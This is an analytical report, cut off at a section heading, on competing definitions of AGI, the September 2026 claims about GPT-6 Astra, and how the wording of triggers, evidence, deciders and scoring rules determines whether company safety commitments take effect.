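# Definitions of AGI and the triggers for company safety commitments

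## What an AGI trigger is and why the term is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. Beyond that, researchers, companies and investors define the term differently, so a system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. This usually does little harm, but it matters when someone has promised to do something once AGI, or some comparable level of AI, arrives. A trigger is the stated condition that brings such a promise into force. If the trigger is loosely worded, the company that made the promise can decide for itself whether the condition has been met.

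### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes his statement "I think we're there" from the Washington Post.

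Brockman was vaguer in a longer interview recorded before Astra's launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. His forecast therefore relied on other people's definitions of AGI and did not specify which of the three models would meet them.

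When a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from The New Stack. The trigger had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and without it Brockman could announce the AGI era with no contractual consequences.

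A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, linked the claim to the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained Astra, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had already announced AGI in March that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless not long before the September post. The AGI Society, a research association for the field, examined both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either.

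OpenAI itself may not have made the claim, despite what headlines suggested. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thinks Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of that kind in the launch materials. Brockman's answer to the direct question fits Business Standard's account better. So does a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who only days earlier had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best a marketing one, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

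Altman has since made larger claims about AI without calling it AGI. In Abu Dhabi on 2 November, he said AI was "mostly smarter" than the best scientists, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). In early December, he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He does not declare AGI in either report, and OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared it by early December.

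### Why more evidence may not settle the word

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use in the 2000s. For years, a small group used the term to describe their goal of building thinking machines, which most of the field no longer stated as an aim. Goertzel recalls, in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "people thought you were a nutcase" for even raising it.

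The group cared more about generality than about any particular level of skill. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Since then, people have conflated generality with skill, and many now say AGI when they mean AI far beyond human ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks this is a mistake, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at its narrow task. He considers the first large language models AGI because they were general, though clumsy, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, says even today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not have to read the whole internet first.

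Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that such disagreements will not disappear as the science matures. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that certain terms in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested". Such a term both describes a thing and praises it. It has several parts that people can weigh differently, and new cases can change its use. The rival parties also know that its meaning is disputed, and each uses the dispute to its own advantage. If AGI is such a term, more evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the argument. Aguilera Briones cites the 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, in which people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether the term applied.

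He also tested the idea on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked this claim against five families of definition, and it held only under those based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological profile of mental abilities, or the efficiency of learning new skills. The result under economic definitions was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. On a sixth view, whether a system is AGI is not a yes-or-no question.

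This is little more than an illustration. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose and scored the definitions alone, and he used evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's much higher scores on a newer test of skill learning might change at least one of the verdicts. Aguilera Briones also leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the requirement that the rivals all try to live up to a shared original example.

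Part of the dispute may arise simply because Agüera y Arcas and Bach use one word for two properties, which they could resolve by each saying which property he means. A contract or a company policy can likewise stipulate a meaning for its own purposes. But stipulating a meaning does not remove conflicts of interest, because whoever writes the definition also fixes the moment at which somebody may say that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones is right that this moment can move valuations and set off or delay regulation. Huang's interest in selling processors is a good reason not to let him write the test for AGI, though it does not make his claim false.

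### Definition, trigger and commitment

A definition of AGI describes what counts as AGI but doesn't by itself require anyone to act when a system fits it. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A trigger ties a condition to a consequence, and the condition need not mention AGI. A commitment is the whole promise, including what the company will do once the condition holds.

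OpenAI's safety measures for Astra did not depend on agreement about whether the model "is AGI", though arguments over that question often assume that settling the definition would settle what the company must do. Brockman's remarks about the AGI era put OpenAI under no new obligation. But in the same week, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards even while a model is still in development, according to extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, as Fried reported, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

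Promises of this kind go by the name of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated condition, then stated safeguards will be in place. An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a payments company uses an AI system to help the engineers who repair its service at night. It promises that if the system becomes able to run the night shift alone, it will not be allowed to touch live customer accounts until proper controls exist. Written out in full, the promise has four parts:

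- Condition: the system can run the night shift without human help.
- Evidence: engineers replay thirty past nights in a sealed copy of the service, and the system gets through at least twenty-seven of them.
- Decider: the chief security officer rules on the result within two weeks.
- Duty: the company keeps the system away from live accounts until an outside auditor approves the controls.

Without the evidence clause, the company can truthfully say for years that it has seen no proof, because it never ran the replay. If the manager whose bonus depends on cutting the night shift makes the decision, they may interpret the same replay in their own favor. And if the duty shrinks to "review our controls", the condition can be met in full while nothing changes for customers. The dispute over the meaning of AGI concerns only the condition, so a company could adopt a perfect definition and still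 make a worthless promise.

### Functional tests and capability thresholds

The condition can take two forms. A functional test is based on what AI does in use, either the human job it fills or its effect on the pace of work. For the payments company, a functional test might be that the system handled nine in ten of last quarter's night-time faults and the company stopped scheduling engineers for the shift. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, judged mainly from evaluations of the model. For the same company, the threshold might be that the system repairs ninety out of a hundred standard faults in a laboratory test.

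A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. It might pass the laboratory test, but the engineers might never use it for the job because they do not trust it. It might also do the job despite failing the test, if the company has rearranged the work around its weaknesses. The company can run the laboratory test before it puts the system to work, but it can consult last quarter's repair log only if the system was already working then.

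OpenAI proposed something close to a pure capability threshold in an essay published at the end of November 2026. The essay, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), argues that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Anyone with access to the model and a suitable body of text can calculate it without knowing what work the model does or for whom. The essay is a proposal for shared standards, so developers do not yet have to use this measure.

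Real triggers often combine a functional condition with the evidence used for a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework places a model at the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This condition is functional because it concerns uplift, which is how much more a novice can do with the model than without it. But OpenAI is unlikely to wait for a novice to make a weapon, so it has to judge uplift from evaluations, as it would for a capability threshold.

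The main alternative to an AGI trigger also mixes abilities with jobs. Under this proposal, companies would act when AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams, regardless of whether the AI is general. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken this approach in its own policy. The threshold is a mixture because "can" refers to an ability and the work of a research team is a job that people hold.

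### Frontier safety policies

Most of these triggers appear in frontier safety policies, the documents in which developers set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies, according to METR's comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

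Not every published policy contains a full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, though the companies were not the same in each case. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. Nvidia's chief executive has twice announced AGI, but by METR's count the company had stated no level of ability at which its obligations would change. Its policy did include conditions for halting development.

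These documents were voluntary at first, but the law now requires some of their content. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

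The policies also mostly do without the term "AGI". Magic, a small developer of coding models, called its document an "AGI Readiness Policy", but the dangers it lists are cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replicating systems and biological weapons. METR found three dangers most often across the twelve policies: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert. Automated research is the closest of these to what many people mean by AGI, and a company can write a trigger for it without first defining general intelligence.

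## Defining AGI by the breadth of a system's abilities

The researchers who first used the term AGI cared about how many different things a machine could do, and most academic definitions still start from that idea. They judge a system by the range of tasks it can handle, regardless of whether it fills a job or earns money. Testing for AGI in this sense requires choosing the tasks, finding people to compare the system with, and deciding how to combine the results. These choices can affect the verdict as much as the system's performance does.

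### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted it to cover machines, humans and even dogs. Their starting point was the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to what an agent does and rewards it for doing well, such as a maze or a game of chess. Legg and Hutter add up the agent's success in every possible environment and give more weight to the simple ones:

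Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
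- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose that only two environments existed, a guessing game that a 3-bit program can generate and a maze that takes 10 bits. An agent that always wins the guessing game but never escapes the maze scores 0.125, while one that always escapes the maze but never wins the guessing game scores about 0.001. When the sum includes every possible environment, skill at one complicated task adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

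Nobody can calculate the exact score, because nobody can calculate K. A short program for an environment is often easy to find, but proving that it is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore called the measure "only asymptotically computable" and investigated whether an approximation could serve as a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed another practical test, listed by the AGI Society, that places agents in program-generated interactive environments. *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020) also criticizes the formula as cumbersome and unintuitive.

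Even an exact Υ score would not show when AGI had arrived, because Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for comparing the intelligence of programs and set no threshold. A company that tied a commitment to Υ would have to choose a threshold itself, with no obvious reason to prefer one number to another.

### Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it performs tasks. A system may play Go brilliantly only because its developers gave it an enormous amount of practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, applies this idea to AGI. It counts a system as AGI if the system can learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do, so a system that knew almost everything but learned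 slowly would not qualify.

The foundation's first two benchmarks used puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation now believes that AI models have trained on so many similar puzzles that they no longer need to work out much during the test. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

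ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out both, and then plan their moves. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players can rely only on basic notions, such as that objects persist and shapes have an inside. Most of the games are private, which makes it harder to train on them.

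The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score for that level is (h ÷ a)², with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% for that game. The final score is the average over all games.

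Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for reasoning between moves, however long that takes or however much it costs. The foundation calls this an "opinionated decision". It narrows the meaning of "efficiently" to how much experience a system needs. GPT-6 Astra's run in one set-up cost about $26,000, whereas the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

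The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. Every game is therefore within reach of ordinary people without training, though a typical person may not be able to finish them all. The baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed that level, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. An AI system that matches the baseline in every game has done better than many of the individual testers.

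### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The paper described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach". Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

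The set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and it affects what the model can retain from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that they fit.

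The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at the highest setting. OpenAI had already argued for the same two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly.

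The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW admits that it wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. But the higher score is hard to dismiss as evidence that an AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. The foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because engineers can write strategies for particular games into them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter provides general memory features, and people can also remember their recent thoughts while playing. Astra succeeded with the adapter across the private games.

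With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI, but it acknowledges that Astra has surpassed people by this measure.

It still declines to call Astra AGI. At the launch, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This position is consistent with a definition that requires a system to learn *any* skill a human can. Aguilera Briones makes the related criticism that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

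The drawback of this approach is that it sets no final test for AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target that needs new tests as systems improve, and the foundation is already considering the next ones. A low score can show that a system is not AGI on Chollet's definition, but no score on any existing benchmark can show that it is. A company could tie a commitment to a particular ARC score, but to use the definition itself as a trigger, it would also have to say who decides when no more tests are needed.

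### Levels instead of a single line

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of AGI levels. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains that they rated a system's breadth separately from its performance. A chess program that beats every human is at the top level for performance, but it is narrow. A chatbot that does a wide range of non-physical tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better, counts as Emerging, the lowest level of AGI.

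The next levels compare the system with people who are skilled at the task. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the cut-offs as the 50th percentile of skilled people for Competent AGI and the 90th for Expert AGI. Virtuoso AGI is at the 99th percentile, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. If a hundred professional translators took a translation test, a model that beat sixty of them would be Competent at translation and would need to beat ninety to be Expert.

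A system's rating depends heavily on the group it is compared with. Todd notes that employers hire specialists for most jobs, rather than people at random. A model that drafted contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would look very capable against the general population but fall short of Competent on Morris's scale. According to Todd, even the 2025 update of the paper rated AI as only Emerging.

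The ladder is also incomplete as a test. Scientific American points out that the 2023 paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research". Until someone makes these choices, two evaluators could agree on all of Astra's results and still place it on different levels.

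The levels divide performance into steps but still sort systems into narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property, since systems can have more or less of it. This seems right. If one system can do forty kinds of task and another can do four hundred, there is no particular number in between at which a narrow system becomes a general one. A company can still make a commitment depend on generality if it says what the scale is and where the line falls, just as the law sets a voting age even though people mature gradually.

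### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to provide such a scale. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". A system therefore needs to match one capable person, not the combined expertise of every specialist. The definition leaves out physical skills.

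Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide which abilities matter. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt these groups into ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system that solves all the tasks scores 100, which they treat as AGI.

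| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing clear text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
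| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

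Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, none for adaptation, and full marks for the other three. In the adaptation test, the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and is told only whether each attempt was right.

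GPT-5 had closed most of the gaps in school subjects, but it scored zero for storing new memories, which includes tasks such as remembering a grocery list from earlier or the name of someone the user introduced the day before. It also scored zero out of 4 points for recalling facts without making things up.

These scores are approximate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples in English, but they provide no fixed dataset. People grade the systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so different graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. In their scoring, rhythm and musical judgment together are worth 2 points, the same as calculus.

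Some psychologists reject the idea of measuring general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that strength in one ability can weaken another. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly, but this makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, adding up scores from ten domains does not measure a single underlying ability. The total can still usefully summarize how many things a system can do, just as a decathlon score is useful even though no single ability underlies all ten events.

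In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. They had thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year of the paper, but without a score for Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were talking about, we can't tell whether it meets the best-specified definition of AGI.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, which amounts to taking an average. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile, but a contract or safety policy eventually requires a yes-or-no answer.

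Suppose that a contract counts a system as AGI if it scores at least 70 out of 100 across ten domains, but does not say how to combine the domains. System A scores 95 in eight of them and only 5 in each of the two for long-term memory. System B scores 70 in all ten. There are at least four reasonable ways to produce a single number:

| Rule | System A | System A with memory raised to 35 | System B |
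|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 77 | 83 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores, take the tenth root) | 53 | 78 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of one over each score) | 21 | 71 | 70 |
| Minimum (the lowest score) | 5 | 35 | 70 |

System A counts as AGI under the average rule but under none of the other three. Its developer could truthfully report a score of 77 and its customer a score of 5, even if they agreed on every test result. System A also ranks above System B under the average rule but below it under the other three. A modest improvement in memory turns two of System A's three failures into passes, although its memory score is still only half the pass mark.

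*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the same idea to the real scores, using a family of means controlled by a number p. Each score is raised to the power p, the results are averaged, and the p-th root is taken. This gives the ordinary average when p is 1, the geometric mean when p is 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p becomes very negative. The lower p is, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58% by Fourati's calculation, a point higher than in the original paper, but its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

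Fourati argues that a stricter rule is closer to how minds and machines work. Reasoning depends on working memory, learning depends on long-term memory, and a complex system can do only as much as its weakest essential part allows. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the analogy of an engine with a defective part.

It is a good argument against the plain average, but it does not establish the figure of 24%. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A smaller replacement would have given a lower score. He also finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

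Under the strictest rule, a well-educated deaf adult would fail because they would score close to zero for auditory processing, though nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Requiring a minimum score in every domain makes sense only if every domain is essential, and hearing a rhythm is not. Whoever writes a trigger could avoid both extremes by setting separate minimums only for the abilities that matter to the promise. But to choose those abilities, they would have to know what the promise is meant to prevent, which a general definition of AGI does not specify.

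### Whether current systems already qualify

The AGI Society found no accepted empirical test of AGI, so in September 2026 it assessed Astra against the many tests that researchers have proposed. These go back to Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to converse like a human. They also include the coffee test, in which a machine must make a pot of coffee in a stranger's home, and a set of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain.

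The results Astra does have are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale, so the gaps between them mean little by themselves. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other models. In the same period, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but a more capable internal model produced it.

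The argument that AGI already exists does not require perfect results. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the first large language models general though clumsy, and the models have become much less clumsy since. No human is good at everything either. We would still call a person intelligent if they could discuss law, write software, solve research problems in mathematics and learn new games faster than most people, but were bad at filling in forms. The consultancy Forrester reached a similar conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but it used its own definition, under which current models have reached the first of four stages. Forrester also concedes that these models are unreliable and do not adapt to a user's preferences over months, so its conclusion carries little weight under a stricter definition.

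One argument for defining AGI by breadth is that AI systems are uneven in a way that people are not. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "jagged" profile. Everyone has weaknesses, but people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's exam result is evidence of abilities that the exam did not cover. This may not hold for a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. This argument is stronger than a list of tasks at which AI fails, because that list gets shorter with each new model.

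Hendrycks and colleagues add that some apparent strengths are workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can keep an entire project in its working memory, and one that invents facts can look them up. They call these "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 complicates this criticism, because it rose by 37 points when OpenAI's software preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Someone who thinks AGI must be a property of the model alone can regard the software as a workaround, but there is no reason to discount the gain when assessing the whole system, since customers and attackers will use the software too. Remembering a game for a few minutes is still very different from remembering a colleague's preferences for a year, so the higher score does not resolve the objection about long-term memory.

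A system with uneven abilities may fall short of AGI and still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it. One could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic, another could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, and a third could do all the work of AI research without human help. None of these would need to recognise a rhythm or remember yesterday's grocery list. A company that promised to act only when its AI matched a well-educated adult in every domain could therefore build any of them without triggering its commitment.

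## Defining AGI by the work it does or the money it earns

Some researchers and companies define AGI by what a system produces rather than by which abilities it has. On their definitions, AGI arrives when machines can do people's jobs, transform the economy or earn a great deal of money. Workers and investors care more about these outcomes than about a score for working memory, but someone still has to decide which work counts and how to add it up.

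### From the employment test to powerful AI

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's Imitation Game with the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the research institute MIRI, ranks this test as more demanding than making coffee in a stranger's house or earning a university degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program without a body could do only some of them.

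In 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined transformative AI by its effect on the whole economy, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to include more than AGI. For example, a program that could only design new energy technology might still transform the world.

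The comparison with the industrial revolution does not give a clear threshold. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found all four existing definitions of the term somewhat ambiguous. Timing is also a problem, because people might not agree that a revolution was happening until it was well under way.

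Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks through a computer, as a capable employee would. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition covers work the copies could do, whether or not anyone has hired them. Amodei repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 as the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. He thought it might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026).

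### OpenAI's definition, word by word

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every word in this definition can be interpreted in more than one way.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs constant direction, but it sets no limit on human help. A system might write excellent contracts once a lawyer has gathered the facts and explained what the client wants. Whether it is highly autonomous depends on how much of that preparation counts as part of the work.

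The charter uses the plural "systems" without specifying whether each one must do most of the work by itself. That is the natural reading, but if several systems can qualify together, a company could combine separate programs for contracts, translation and tax returns and claim AGI, although none of them was general.

"Outperform" means doing better, so a tie should not count. It is less clear whether a system outperforms people if it writes slightly worse reports at a hundredth of the price. As with Morris's levels, "humans" could mean the average adult or the best professional in the field.

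"Economically valuable" might cover only paid work, or also work such as cooking and childcare, which some households pay for and others do themselves. "Work" could mean whole jobs or the individual tasks within them. The charter makes no exception for physical work such as bricklaying, which a system that can act only through a computer cannot do.

OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company that put less weight on a future AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

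### How to count "most"

The word "most" causes the largest disagreements. For example, suppose a small country has five occupations, which involve 100 different tasks and pay $100 million a year in wages. An AI system is better than people at every task in two of the occupations and at no other task.

| Occupation | Type of work | Tasks | Yearly wages | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
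| Clerks | Desk | 30 | $20 million | Yes |
| Bookkeepers | Desk | 25 | $20 million | Yes |
| Managers | Desk | 15 | $20 million | No |
| Builders | Physical | 15 | $25 million | No |
| Nurses | Physical | 15 | $15 million | No |

The system outperforms people at 55 of the 100 tasks, so it meets OpenAI's definition if every task counts equally. It fails if tasks are weighted by wages, because the clerks and bookkeepers whose work it covers earn only 40% of the total. Counting only non-physical work excludes the builders and nurses, which leaves $60 million in wages, $40 million of it earned by the clerks and bookkeepers. The system then covers 67% of wages and meets the definition, although its abilities have not changed.

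Whether a system counts as AGI can also change over time. Suppose that employers replace all the clerks and bookkeepers with AI, and competition between AI suppliers cuts the price of the work to a tenth. The country's spending on this work falls from $40 million to $4 million, while the managers still earn $20 million. AI's share of spending on desk work therefore falls from 67% to 17%. If "economically valuable" refers to current prices, the system stops being AGI because the price of its work fell.

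Karnofsky's longer definition avoids this problem by fixing the year. AI meets one of his conditions if it can do the tasks that accounted for either most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. A company using OpenAI's definition as a trigger could also fix the year and accept either measure, but it would still have to decide how to treat physical work.

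### A billion-dollar app and ten hard tasks
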